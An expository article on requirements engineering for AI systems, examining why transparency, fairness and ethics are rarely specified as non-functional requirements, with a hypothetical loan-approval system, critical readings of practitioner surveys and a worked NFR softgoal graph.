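# Transparency, fairness and ethics as non-functional requirements for AI systems, and why requirements engineering neglects them

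## Requirements, quality attributes and learned software

Requirements engineering is the part of software development in which people identify, document and check what a system must do and how well. A requirement is a condition that a system must meet to be accepted. Functional requirements specify what the system does, such as calculating a monthly repayment. Non-functional requirements, also called quality requirements, specify how well it does so or within what limits. They concern properties called quality attributes, such as speed and security and, for systems that use artificial intelligence (AI), transparency, fairness and ethics. Many AI projects never state transparency, fairness or ethical conduct as requirements, and researchers disagree about why.

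Software engineers have long argued about how much requirements work to do before building anything. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) traces this debate. In 1970 Winston Royce complained that requirements were only analysed, not experienced, until testing, so gaps in the analysis surfaced late. In the late 1980s Barry Boehm wanted risk analysis, prototypes and simulation to determine whether development could proceed. The agile movement instead cut requirements down to user stories, short statements of who wants what from a system and why, and trusted developers' expertise for the rest. Breaux and Singhal expect a return towards planning. AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and uses tools to pursue a user's goal, now write code cheaply, which leaves people to state what they want and check whether they got it.

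### A system that approves or refuses loans

An ordinary hypothetical case is a lender that wants software to decide applications for personal loans. Applicants enter their income, debts, employment and the amount they want to borrow. The software adds their repayment history, then approves or refuses the loan. A loan officer can overrule the software and takes calls from applicants it has refused. Managers are responsible for the losses when borrowers default, and a regulator can inspect the whole process.

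The lender could build this in two ways. Analysts could write the rules by hand, such as refusing any applicant whose repayments would exceed 40% of net income. Or developers could train a model on records of past loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted. The model would estimate each new applicant's probability of default, and the software would refuse anyone above a cut-off such as 8%. Software whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data, as in the second approach, is a learned system.

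Either way the work begins with elicitation, which means finding out what the requirements are from people, documents or observation. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a reference guide to the software engineering body of knowledge, lists many kinds of stakeholders, including people whom a successful project may harm. For the lender, these are creditworthy applicants whom the software will wrongly refuse, and they are also the people least likely to attend a meeting about it. Even willing informants leave things out, because much of what they know is tacit. A loan officer may know that seasonal workers look insolvent every February and never think to mention it. Analysts therefore use a variety of techniques, such as interviews, workshops, observation, questionnaires and prototypes. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), for example, describes a small study of trust in a human-resources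 chatbot. The researchers interviewed six employees with different roles and experience of AI, tested a prototype with synthetic data, and then held follow-up interviews.

Specification means writing the requirements down. The *SWEBOK Guide* names two recurring faults in the requirements of real projects: ambiguity, where a sentence has several readings and only one is right, and incompleteness, where a need never reaches the engineers. The usual remedy for ambiguity is an acceptance criterion, a test or threshold that decides whether the system has met the requirement. "The system shall decide quickly" has no such criterion. A scenario can supply one: given an applicant with a net income of €2,000 a month and repayments of €900, when the applicant submits the form, then the system refuses the loan. But the guide acknowledges that precision alone does not make requirements more complete.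 A team could write fifty precise scenarios about repayments and none about whether men and women with the same finances get the same decision.

*Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) defines validation as confirming that the requirements match what stakeholders need, and verification as confirming that a product fulfils its specification. The loan software could pass verification by applying the 40% rule without error, even if the rule shut out people who would have repaid, a fault that only validation would catch.

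Requirements management keeps the requirements in order as things change. It relies mainly on traceability, the ability to follow a requirement back to its source and forward to design, tests and operation. If consumer-credit law changes, a lender with good traces can go from the amended clause to the requirement based on it, and from there to the code and tests, instead of having to read everything.

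### Functional and non-functional requirements

The line between functional and non-functional requirements is less settled than textbooks suggest. In *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007), Glinz compared thirteen published entries on the term "non-functional requirement", two of them from standards that left it undefined, and found no consensus after more than twenty years of use. He defines a non-functional requirement as "an attribute of or a constraint on a system". Attributes cover performance (timing, speed, volume) and specific qualities such as reliability or security. Constraints limit the choice of solutions beyond what the functions and attributes require, often for legal or cultural reasons.

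For the loan system, "The system shall calculate the monthly repayment for the sum and term entered" is a functional requirement, and "The system shall return 99% of decisions within 30 seconds" is a non-functional one.

However, a requirement's wording can mislead, as Glinz shows with a security example. Under every definition he compared, a demand that the system prevent unauthorised access to customer data is non-functional, even with a number added, such as a probability of unauthorised access below one in 100,000. If the demand is reworded so that the database must admit only users with a valid name and password, it becomes functional under the same definitions, although the concern behind it is the same. Glinz therefore classifies a requirement by why somebody stated it. He asks in a fixed order whether the reason was to specify behaviour or data, to limit timing or volume, to secure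 a specific quality, or to impose some other restriction. By that reasoning, "The system shall send each refused applicant the main reasons" can belong with transparency, even though it reads like a function.

The *SWEBOK Guide* instead treats as functional any requirement a team would still need to state if it had a perfect computer, with infinite speed, no cost and no failures. Fairness would be functional by this test, since a perfect computer could still refuse people for bad reasons. Glinz's definition allows fairness to count as non-functional, both as a quality and as a legal constraint. Two researchers using these different definitions can therefore count different numbers of non-functional requirements in the same document without either making a mistake.

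Glinz also observes that performance has agreed units, such as seconds, but other attributes have no generally agreed measures. Eliciting them therefore always includes getting stakeholders to agree on how to measure them. Requirements engineers call a goal with no sharp criterion of fulfilment a softgoal. This matters for AI because a team that skips the conversation about fairness ends up with neither a fairness requirement nor an agreed way to measure fairness.

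### When the rules come from data

*Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers of a learned system infer its rules from training data instead of writing them as program code. To work out what this means for requirements, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, one of whom builds systems for judging creditworthiness and loan losses. Four interviews are enough to show where the old requirements methods run into problems, but not how common those problems are.

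The first difficulty is that learned software does not state its rules in code that a reviewer can read. If a programmer writes a line that raises women's insurance rates by 20%, a reviewer can find and delete it. Training can produce the same effect through many numerical weights, without any such line. Deleting the column for sex does not guarantee that the effect disappears, because part-time work or a particular occupation can act as a proxy for sex.

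The outputs are also statistical. A model that estimates a probability of default will refuse some people who would have repaid, and debugging cannot eliminate all of these errors. Accuracy figures can mislead. One of the data scientists gave the example of a dataset in which 10% of the entries are errors, where a program that never reports an error is right 90% of the time. Likewise, if one borrower in ten defaults, software that approves everybody is 90% accurate but useless. A team writing requirements for a learned system has to specify which mistakes are tolerable and how often, and it can then hardly avoid asking who bears them.

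The system also changes over time. Borrowers behave differently in a recession than in a boom, so the lender retrains the model on newer records, and an applicant refused in March may get a loan in April with an identical form. Vogelsang and Borg conclude that validation has to continue throughout operation and that the requirements should state when and how often to retrain. A fairness test run before the retraining applies to a model no longer in use. Agents add another source of variation. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, note that agents have a non-deterministic core, use outside tools in the middle of a task and are free to decide when to act. If the lender put an agent in front of the loan model to collect documents and answer questions, two applicants could ask the same thing on the same afternoon and get different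 answers.

Payroll software multiplies hours by rates and subtracts tax, following rules set by law and the employment contract. Its buyers care about correct figures, security and whether it runs on time. Making it transparent takes little extra work because an employee can check the result with a payslip and a calculator, and most questions of fairness concern whoever set the wages. Hand-written rules can discriminate too, as Vogelsang and Borg acknowledge, but people can read them. The learned loan system judges applicants by a rule that nobody at the lender wrote, and the applicants cannot redo the calculation. If the lender wants the system to give reasons, treat people equally or avoid making harmful loans, someone has to specify those requirements beforehand and check afterwards that the system meets them.

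### Transparency, explainability, fairness and ethical requirements

Transparency means that information about a system, its data and its decisions is available to a given audience. A refused loan applicant needs the reasons and a way to correct a wrong entry, while a regulator needs to know where the training records came from. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) defines a system as transparent to a role when it can, in principle, provide the information people in that role need. "In principle" may be a low bar, since a lender could store its reasons and never send them. The paper also treats the recipient's ability to understand the information as an important part of transparency.

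Explainability, the ability of a system to give a particular audience reasons for an output, is one part of transparency. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025) also treats it this way. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), however, defines explainability as a system's ability to provide information that helps a human understand the system, which would include much more than reasons for a single output.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) credits Köhl and colleagues with a 2019 template for writing explainability requirements. The template has blanks for the system, the target group, the context, the thing to explain and the aspect of it that matters. For the lender, it might read: "The loan system must be explainable to refused applicants, in the refusal letter, with respect to the main grounds of the refusal." Critics replied that the template leaves open what exactly the system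 has to explain. A team filling it in still has to choose between the inputs, the training data, the model's general behaviour and much else.

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups. The word "unjustified" matters because the purpose of the loan system is to treat applicants differently. The system may consider income, but it must not discriminate on characteristics such as sex or ethnicity, which are called protected attributes. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) lists finance among the fields where unfair outputs can do serious social harm. There are several competing formal definitions of equal treatment. According to *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025), fairness requirements can differ even within one domain, so two lenders might have good reasons for writing different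 ones.

An ethical requirement is one that a team derives from an ethical principle, a professional code or a stakeholder's values. It can cover more than transparency and fairness. For example, a loan may be profitable, legal and offered to everyone on equal terms, and still ruin the borrower. A lender that objects to this could require the system to approve only loans whose repayments leave the applicant at least a set sum each month after rent and food. This requirement is easy to test, but it is harder to say whether it captures what the lender ought to care about.

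### Four kinds of neglect

A project can neglect a quality in four ways, and each is a separate failure:

- **Not elicited.** Nobody asks the compliance officer, the loan officers or any refused applicant what fair treatment would involve.
- **Not documented.** The team talks it over, agrees that sex should make no difference, and writes nothing down. A developer who joins in the spring never hears of it.
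- **Not tested.** The specification contains the words "shall be fair" with no acceptance criterion, or with one that nobody runs.
- **Not traced.** A test exists, but no one can connect it to the law or promise behind it, and no one knows to repeat it after retraining.

One failure does not imply the others. A data scientist may compare approval rates for men and women even if no requirement calls for it, in which case a study of requirements documents would find neglect but a study of test code would not. The findings also depend on where researchers look for requirements. An international survey, *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), found that the most common format was the interactive notebook, a working file that mixes code, results and comments. A researcher who looked only for a formal specification would miss any requirements recorded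 in notebooks. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, 2025) drew on 26 interviews with practitioners across 23 countries. They knew about fairness, but their practices were inconsistent and fairness often became a lower priority. Practitioners can be aware of fairness and still have any of the four failures, and a percentage for "neglect" means little until one knows which failure the researchers counted.

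There are five competing explanations for why requirements engineering neglects transparency, fairness and ethics in AI systems, and more than one could be true. The simplest is that AI projects skip requirements work that other software projects do routinely. A second, represented by Vogelsang and Borg, is that learned systems need different quality requirements, which established lists and methods do not supply. Third, Cannavale and colleagues argue from interviews with 36 practitioners that teams building agents cannot set requirements in advance and have to discover them by watching how the system behaves. A fourth explanation is that organisations include these qualities only when a law, a client or an auditor obliges them to. The fifth is that ethics cannot be reduced to a quality attribute, so a team that treats it as one, like response time, leaves part of it out.

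## How often AI projects leave out transparency, fairness and ethics

Each of the five explanations assumes that AI projects often leave out transparency, fairness and ethics. Two surveys of practitioners provide figures on how often this happens. Antonio Alves, Marcos Kalinowski and colleagues ran the larger one for *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*. Between January and April 2022, they sent a questionnaire to people at their partner companies and posted the link on social media. They received 276 responses and analysed the 188 complete ones, which came from 25 countries. Data scientists were the largest group, followed by project leaders and developers. Most respondents had worked on machine learning systems for only a few years.

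### Which qualities practitioners called critical

The researchers gave respondents a list of non-functional requirements and asked which typically played a major role, "in terms of criticality", in projects they had worked on. Respondents could tick as many as they liked. Alves (2024) later analysed the Brazilian answers separately.

| Answer | All countries (169 people) | Brazil (71 people) |
|---|---|---|
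| Data quality | 70% | 69% |
| Model reliability | 43% | 37% |
| System performance | 41% | 35% |
| Model explainability | 38% | 38% |
| System usability | 30% | 25% |
| Model transparency | 9th of 16 qualities, between 11% and 30% | 8th of 16, between 13% and 25% |
| Model ethics and fairness | 12th of 16 qualities, between 11% and 30% | 10th of 16, between 13% and 25% |
| Non-functional requirements not considered | 11% | 13% |

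The ranges for transparency and for ethics and fairness are inferences, because the researchers give exact percentages only for the most popular answers and for "not considered", and show the rest as bars in descending order. In the international chart, both qualities fall between usability, which about 50 people ticked, and "not considered", which about 18 ticked. So at least seven in ten respondents did not count ethics and fairness among their projects' critical requirements, and the figure could be close to nine in ten.

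An empty box does not prove neglect, though, because the question was about priorities. A team at the lender might have written a fairness requirement and tested it every month, but still regarded data quality as the critical matter. Another team might have ticked fairness because everyone cared about it, without writing anything down. The answers therefore measure whether practitioners remember a quality as having mattered, which comes before the four failures. Teams are unlikely to have carefully specified and tested many qualities that they did not remember as important, but the survey cannot rule it out.

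The survey may make fairness look more neglected than it is, because the published percentages combine people who build different kinds of systems. Someone whose system predicts when a pump will fail has little reason to tick fairness, but the percentages count that person together with someone whose system scores loan applicants. A better measure of neglect would include only systems that affect people in ways where fairness is at stake.

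Two other features of the survey, by contrast, tend to make it understate how often projects leave out ethics and fairness. Respondents chose from a fixed list, and ticking "ethics and fairness" is easier than thinking of fairness unprompted. They were also describing their own work, and few people like to say that they ignored ethics. Nobody checked the answers against project documents.

The survey's list of answers makes transparency look less important to practitioners than it is, because explainability, which is one part of transparency, had its own box. A data scientist who wanted refused applicants to get reasons could have ticked only explainability. At 38%, explainability was one of the most popular answers, so practitioners did regard at least this part of transparency as important. Fairness had no second box and shared its only one with ethics, so it is impossible to tell how many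 people who ticked it had discrimination in mind. The survey is therefore better evidence of a low priority for fairness and ethics than for transparency.

The 11% who said that their projects did not consider non-functional requirements at all are easier to interpret, because those projects did not elicit, document, test or trace fairness as one. A few more people wrote under "other" that they had not reflected on non-functional requirements. But these teams neglected everything on the list, including speed and security, so their answers don't show whether teams neglect ethical qualities in particular.

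The published percentages are also less precise than they look. The researchers report a 95% confidence interval of 10.5% to 10.8% for the "not considered" answer, which is far too narrow for a survey of 169 people. They used bootstrapping, drawing 1,000 new samples at random from the answers already collected. The width of their interval matches the uncertainty in the average of those samples, which they could shrink by drawing more without surveying anyone else. The usual formula for 169 answers gives an interval about thirty times wider, roughly 6% to 15%, and even that assumes a random sample. The researchers acknowledge that they could not draw one, because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of people who build learned systems. Most of their answers came from Europe and South America.

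### The Brazilian subset

Of the 188 complete responses, 72 came from Brazil, more than from any other country. Among the Brazilian respondents, 58% worked for companies with over 2,000 staff, compared with 45% in the whole survey. Their answers on non-functional requirements were much the same as in the whole survey, except that they were somewhat less interested in model reliability.

The Brazilian respondents are also counted in the international total, where they make up about 42% of the answers to this question, so the similarity confirms less than it appears to. About nine of the 18 people who said their projects did not consider non-functional requirements worked in Brazil. The other nine or so were among the 98 respondents from elsewhere, which gives 9%, against 13% in Brazil. Two or three people answering differently would close that gap. The same caution applies to the slightly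 higher rank of ethics and fairness in Brazil.

The publication dates can also mislead, because the papers of 2023, 2024 and 2025 all draw on one survey from early 2022. *Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) extends the Brazilian analysis, for example by comparing the problems of agile and traditional projects, but it uses the same survey answers. Finding similar percentages in all three papers therefore does not make those percentages more certain.

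### Who handled the requirements and whether they wrote them down

When asked who dealt with requirements in their organisations, 56% of the international respondents named project leads, 55% data scientists, 30% business analysts and 11% requirements engineers. Only two respondents described themselves as requirements engineers. In Brazil, 61% named data scientists, 50% project leads and 8% requirements engineers, while one person (1.5%) named testers.

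Alves points out that the job title "requirements engineer" is also uncommon in conventional software projects, where business analysts and others do much of the same work, so its rarity in AI projects does not mean that nobody handled requirements. The figures show who did the work, but not how well they did it. Data quality may have come first among the critical qualities because data scientists, who spend much of their time on data, were the largest group of respondents. A survey of compliance officers or refused loan applicants could have produced a very different list.

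The survey's question about documentation comes closest to measuring one of the four failures. About 17% of respondents (29 of 171) said that requirements in their projects were typically "not documented", and the Brazilian figure was also 17%. A project that documents no requirements cannot have documented one on fairness. However, respondents could choose several answers, so some of the 29 may also have worked on projects that did document requirements.

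The other respondents kept their requirements in notebooks, user stories, lists and prototypes, but the researchers did not ask whether any of these mentioned fairness. Similarly, some 56% of respondents used interviews and 43% used workshops to elicit requirements, but the researchers did not record whether these teams asked stakeholders about fairness. None of the five questions on requirements covered whether teams tested a particular quality or traced it to its source.

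### Which requirements practitioners specified

The second survey is much smaller but covered specification more directly. Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asked 29 professionals which types of requirements they worked with in AI projects. For the AI part of the system, 21 specified functional requirements and 15 specified data requirements, which concern how a team collects and manages data. Only seven specified non-functional requirements, and six specified ethical requirements, the fewest for any type listed. Three specified no requirements when building AI.

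These answers concern the second failure, missing documentation, and explicitly cover ethical requirements. Ethical and non-functional requirements had separate boxes, and some people may have ticked both, so at most 13 people specified either. At least 16 of the 29, more than half, therefore specified neither.

The unsettled line between functional and non-functional requirements complicates the survey's results. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) classifies fairness as non-functional but transparency and explainability as functional, on the grounds that developers meet them by building functions, such as one that explains a decision. A respondent who shared this view and had specified an explanation screen would have ticked "functional requirements". Some of the 21 people in that group may therefore have been working on transparency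 without the survey recording it. Fairness requirements are less likely to have been missed this way, though a respondent could have put one under data requirements, such as a rule that the training records must include enough women.

For the conventional parts of their systems, too, fewer respondents specified non-functional requirements (eight) than functional ones (16). The gap is wider for the AI parts, at seven to 21, but only one fewer respondent specified non-functional requirements there. That difference is too small to show that AI makes the neglect worse.

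The sample was small and not random. Ahmad and colleagues approached professional contacts, asked them to forward the link and advertised on LinkedIn, Twitter and Reddit. Of the 65 people who agreed to take part, 29 finished. Sixteen of the 29 were researchers, although 12 of these also reported another role, and the most common field of application was education. Even if the sample had been random, six people out of 29 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 10% and 38%. People who volunteer for a survey on human-centred AI probably care more about ethical requirements than most developers do, in which case the share in ordinary projects would be lower.

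Answers to another part of the questionnaire seem to conflict with these results. Participants saw lists of tasks from industry guidelines and selected those that belonged in requirements work. Only four said that their projects left explainability and trust out of that work, yet just seven specified non-functional requirements for the AI part. The wording probably explains some of the difference. Participants could select tasks that they thought requirements engineers *should* address as well as those that they did address, so the answers mix opinion with practice. The same problem affects the finding that only ten participants tried to reduce bias when selecting data. That low number is more worrying if some of the ten meant only that it should be done.

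Few respondents in either survey named quality requirements as a difficulty in requirements work. In the Brazilian data, dealing with new quality attributes came last among nine difficult activities, far behind managing customers' expectations. In the survey by Ahmad and colleagues, problems with non-functional requirements and inclusive design attracted the least interest, while the most common complaint was uncertainty about what AI models can do. It seems more likely that many practitioners had never tried to specify fairness than that they find it easy, since people seldom report difficulty with work they have not done, but neither survey included a question about this.

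Ahmad and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the low number of ethical requirements. Practitioners may not think ethics is important, may lack time and money, may see ethics as a high-level objective that does not belong among system requirements, or may not understand what an ethical requirement is. The researchers call for further investigation.

### Objectives that never become requirements

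In their roadmap, Lu and colleagues also write that responsible-AI requirements are in practice "either omitted or mostly stated as high-level project objectives". By responsible AI they mean AI that meets legal and ethical standards, including privacy, safety, fairness and transparency.

Unlike omission, a high-level objective documents a quality, but it gives the team nothing to test. If the only mention of fairness in the lender's project plan were "Our system will treat every customer fairly", a survey that asked only whether the project had "considered fairness" would count it as a success.

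Lu and colleagues recommend making ethical requirements measurable where this is sensible and avoiding vague ones that nobody can verify. Their description of current practice is plausible, but the evidence they give for it is thin. Their roadmap draws on a systematic review of 159 studies, which included only papers that proposed concrete solutions for responsible AI, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary projects need those solutions. They give no percentage and cite no particular study when they state that requirements are omitted. The same group (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers about AI ethics principles and how to implement them for *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*. These interviews give the observation some support, but there are too few of them to show what proportion of projects it fits.

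### Whether the figures still hold

Both surveys predate the spread of large language models through industry. The larger one closed in April 2022, and Ahmad and colleagues submitted their paper that June, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In early 2022, a team building a machine learning system would often have trained its own model, so data quality was an obvious concern. A team that builds on another company's language model may never see the training data, and may care less about data quality and more about misleading answers or what the model does with customers' information. Fairness may have moved up or down the list since then, but the 2022 answers can't show whether it did.

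Newer studies suggest that the problem persists, although they don't provide a new percentage. For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), researchers in Gothenburg interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and checked the results with four industry experts. They found a gap between research and practice. In particular, practitioners were not turning ethical decision-making into concrete steps in AI development, and had little working guidance on how to do so. This resembles the complaint about high-level objectives three years earlier. Because the gap is between principles and daily work, it suggests missing tests and traces more than a lack of awareness. Boufaied's interviews on fairness, published in December 2025, suggest the same.

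*Operationalizing AI Ethics in the Public Sector*, by Siqueira de Cerqueira and Abrahamsson, presents another survey, which repeats and extends earlier research in Brazilian public organisations and covers generative AI. Brazil has a general data protection law but no national framework for AI ethics, so these organisations have firmer rules on privacy than on fairness or transparency. The survey is designed to measure awareness, the maturity of institutional governance and gaps in capability. A public body could do well on all three and still buy a benefits system whose specification contains no fairness requirement. To find that out, someone would have to read the specification and then check the test results.

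## The view that AI projects skip established requirements work

The simplest explanation for the neglect of transparency, fairness and ethics is that AI teams skip ordinary requirements work. Engineers have long known how to find out what stakeholders want, write it down and test it, and they had methods for vague qualities well before the current AI boom. If the lender's data scientists never asked what fair treatment meant, they need training, or a colleague who knows these methods, more than they need new research.

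Farahani, Pasquale and colleagues argue in *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* that unfair decisions often occur because nobody specified fairness explicitly, although people usually blame flawed algorithms or biased data. They acknowledge that fairness requirements are hard to elicit, so telling teams to write them may not be enough.

### Familiar problems

The main evidence for this view comes from the international survey by Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues. They asked practitioners to describe, in their own words, up to three problems they had faced in understanding the task and its requirements. The 262 answers were mostly about poor understanding of the business, unclear goals, unrealistic expectations, bad communication, and unavailable or uninterested customers and experts.

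People who build conventional software have similar complaints. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016) surveyed 228 organisations in ten countries and asked each to pick its five most critical problems from a list of 21. Incomplete or hidden requirements came first, at 48%, followed by poor communication with the customer, at 41%. A third chose changing goals, and a third chose overly abstract requirements. In *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Alves and colleagues argue that "comparable problems may have comparable solutions" and recommend adapting established practices for AI projects and spreading their use.

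The two sets of problems do resemble each other, but only loosely. Practitioners in the AI survey answered in their own words, while the conventional organisations chose from a fixed list of 21 problems. Some of the same researchers worked on both surveys and sorted the answers under similar headings, which may make the two sets of problems look more alike than they are. Neither comparison is specifically about ethical qualities. "Unclear / unmeasurable non-functional requirements" was on the list, but it was not among the six problems that organisations chose most often.

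Alves and colleagues also found that AI teams used workshops slightly less than conventional teams, and user stories and requirements lists much less. They suggest this may be because few AI teams have a requirements engineer. Their figures for conventional teams come from *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (2018), for which Wagner and colleagues invited one representative per organisation. The AI survey had no such limit, so some of the difference could come from who answered.

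### Methods that predate the AI boom

The claim that the methods already existed is easier to support. In 1992, John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon published an early version of the NFR Framework, a method for handling non-functional requirements. In *Using Non-Functional Requirements to Systematically Support Change*, Chung, Nixon and Yu (1995) treated qualities such as confidentiality as goals that developers pursue throughout a project, weighing trade-offs and recording their reasons.

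*The NFR Framework in Action*, a chapter of a 2000 book by Chung, Nixon, Yu and Mylopoulos, uses the example of a system for credit card accounts. The developer starts with softgoals such as "secure accounts" and splits them into more specific ones, such as confidentiality. The developer joins sub-goals with an AND if the parent goal needs all of them, or with an OR if any one is enough. Because a programmer can't build "fast response" directly, the developer then attaches design options that can be built, such as an index. Each option may also help or hurt other softgoals. For example, storing data uncompressed makes the system faster but takes up more space.

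The developer then chooses among the options and works upwards through the graph, noting which goals each choice helps or hurts. If some choices help a goal and others hurt it, the developer decides whether the result is good enough and writes down why. Chung and his co-authors took this standard from the economist Herbert Simon, who used the word "satisficing" for accepting a solution that is good enough even if it isn't the best. They also provided catalogues of qualities, techniques and common side effects for developers to start from.

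Julio Leite and Claudia Cappelli applied the framework to transparency. In *Software Transparency*, Leite counts software as transparent if it makes the information it handles transparent and also explains how it works, what it does and why. He described a graph of 27 detailed softgoals in four clusters that he and his colleagues had built from an extensive survey and checked with questionnaires. The later catalogue has 33 softgoals in five groups: accessibility, usability, informativeness, understandability and auditability. In their own *Software Transparency*, Leite and Cappelli (2010) focused mainly on public services and citizens' right to know, but a refused loan applicant wants much the same kind of information.

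Work on fairness also started early, although it addressed a different problem. Finkelstein, Harman and colleagues (2008), in *"Fairness Analysis" in Requirements Assignments*, asked how a company should choose features for its next release when its customers want different things. Let $x_i$ be 1 if requirement $i$ goes into the release and 0 if it does not, and let $v_{ij}$ be the value that customer $j$ places on it. Customer $j$ then receives a total value of

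$$V_j = \sum_i v_{ij}\,x_i$$

By this measure, a release is fair if the totals differ little between customers, so the researchers searched for releases with a low standard deviation and a high average. They also tried measuring fairness by the number of requirements each customer got, and by combining the percentage of each customer's desired value with the money spent on that customer. These measures can give different results. For example, if two customers each get two requirements, but one values both at 5 and the other values both at 1, they get the same number of requirements but total values of 10 and 2.

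The researchers tested their method on 35 requirements for Motorola's handheld devices, with four mobile operators as the customers. Among the best releases they found, those that fulfilled more requirements on average also treated the operators less equally. So requirements engineers were already measuring competing definitions of fairness in 2008, but they were measuring it among customers who could tell Motorola what they wanted. A lender could divide new features evenly among its departments and still build software that unfairly refused loans to women.

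### A softgoal graph for the loan system

Suppose the lender's team uses the NFR Framework to plan for transparency and starts with three softgoals: transparent decisions, privacy of personal data, and security. *Exploring LLMs on Supporting the Elicitation of Knowledge for NFR Catalogs* (Portugal, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes security as "orthogonal" to transparency, meaning that it is related to transparency but does not directly contribute to it. The team therefore places security beside transparency in the graph, not under it, and does the same with privacy.

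For simplicity, the team uses three of the five groups in the transparency catalogue and joins them with an AND:

- **Informativeness:** a refused applicant learns the main reasons for the refusal.
- **Understandability:** the applicant can follow those reasons without financial training.
- **Auditability:** the regulator can reconstruct any decision.

The team then lists design options and marks whether each would help (+) or hurt (−) a softgoal.

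| Design option | Informative | Understandable | Auditable | Privacy | Security | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a letter with the main reasons | + | + | | | − | Yes |
| Publish the whole model and its cut-off | + | − | | − | − | No |
| Show applicants similar cases that were approved | + | + | | − | | No |
| Log each decision with its data and model version | | | + | − | + | Yes |
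| Let only auditors and two named employees open the log | | | | + | + | Yes |

The first three options are alternative ways to inform applicants, so the team needs only one, and it chooses the letter. Publishing the model would give applicants the most information, but few could understand it. Publishing it could also expose details of past borrowers and show fraudsters which false entries would get them a loan. Similar approved cases would be easy to understand, but an applicant in a small town might recognise a neighbour in one of them.

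The letter covers the first two parts of transparency and the log covers the third, so the team can mark transparency as satisfied. Privacy has one mark in favour and one against, because few people can open the log but it stores personal data. The team accepts this and records why: "Auditors need the log, and access is limited to them and two employees." Security has two marks in favour and one against, since even a short list of reasons could help a fraudster. For this, the team writes, "The letter gives reasons but not the cut-off." If the lender later wants to let its marketing department use the log, someone can look up the original reasoning and see that it no longer holds.

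This is more than most teams in the surveys seem to have written down, and it requires no new method. But the marks are only the team's judgements. Marking "Understandable" as satisfied means the team thinks the letter is clear enough, and nobody has yet tried it on an applicant. The team also assumes that the software can supply the true reasons for a refusal, which a trained model does not do by itself. The book's specialised catalogues cover accuracy, security and performance, so they are little help in getting those reasons.

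### Neglect in conventional projects

Most conventional projects do not have good records of their quality requirements, which counts against the view that AI teams are skipping work that other teams do routinely. Robiolo, Scott and colleagues (2019), in *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation*, analysed 398 responses to a 2018 survey of software practitioners. Respondents said which of eight qualities were particularly important in their project and which they explicitly considered in their requirements documentation.

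| Quality | Called it important | Of these, did not document it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 107 | 68 (64%) |
| Portability | 77 | 46 (60%) |
| Maintainability | 228 | 123 (54%) |
| Reliability | 239 | 122 (51%) |
| Compatibility | 169 | 70 (41%) |
| Performance | 233 | 90 (39%) |
| Security | 205 | 80 (39%) |
| Usability | 255 | 97 (38%) |

Robiolo and colleagues report lower percentages than these because they divide by all 398 respondents, including those who did not think the quality was important. Their figure for maintainability, for example, is 31%. The better measure of neglect is how often people fail to document a quality they consider important, which happened 46% of the time across all eight qualities.

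Agile methods explain little of this. On average across the eight qualities, 27% of all respondents in purely agile projects called a quality important without documenting it, compared with 22% of all respondents in purely plan-driven projects. The groups had only 63 and 37 respondents, respectively, so the difference may be due to chance.

The survey may overstate the neglect. Robiolo and colleagues point out that some teams may rely on company-wide standards or good coding habits and see no need to repeat them for each project. The survey also did not cover whether anyone tested these qualities.

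Interviews have produced similar findings, though. Robiolo and colleagues summarise several earlier studies, including one from 2003 in which Borg and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at two organisations and found that both prioritised functional requirements. Ameller and colleagues found in 2012 that software architects often did not document non-functional requirements, and that any documents they had were usually imprecise and rarely kept up to date.

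For *Documentation of Quality Requirements in Agile Software Development* (2020), Behutiye, Seppänen and colleagues interviewed 15 people at four companies, which ranged from a web developer with fewer than 100 employees to a telecommunications company with over 100,000. Some teams recorded quality requirements in user stories or issue trackers, while others only talked about them. An executive at one company said that there was "no single practice". Another company had a written guideline that listed types of quality requirement and gave examples of how to document each, so at least one company was using established methods.

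There is less evidence about testing. Behutiye and colleagues cite research by Alsaqaf and colleagues on large agile projects spread over several sites. Teams struggled to write tests for quality requirements and to include them in the "definition of done", the checklist an agile team uses to decide whether work is finished. One reason was that the teams did not clearly understand the qualities.

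### Old neglect and unused remedies

These findings undermine the claim that AI teams are unusually careless about quality requirements. So does the survey by Ahmad and colleagues, in which the conventional parts of systems fared little better than the AI parts. The comparison by Alves and colleagues suggests that AI teams may do less requirements work overall, but a team that adopted the habits of an average conventional project would probably still leave many important qualities undocumented.

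The other half of the view, that established methods would help if teams used them, is harder to judge. Conventional projects also neglected quality requirements, so AI cannot be the only cause. But the NFR Framework was well over a decade old when Ameller and colleagues interviewed their architects, and the transparency catalogue is now 16 years old. Portugal and colleagues, who include Leite himself, describe the catalogue as widely applied "in academia". If engineers have had good methods for this long and seldom used them, telling AI teams about them is unlikely to change much.

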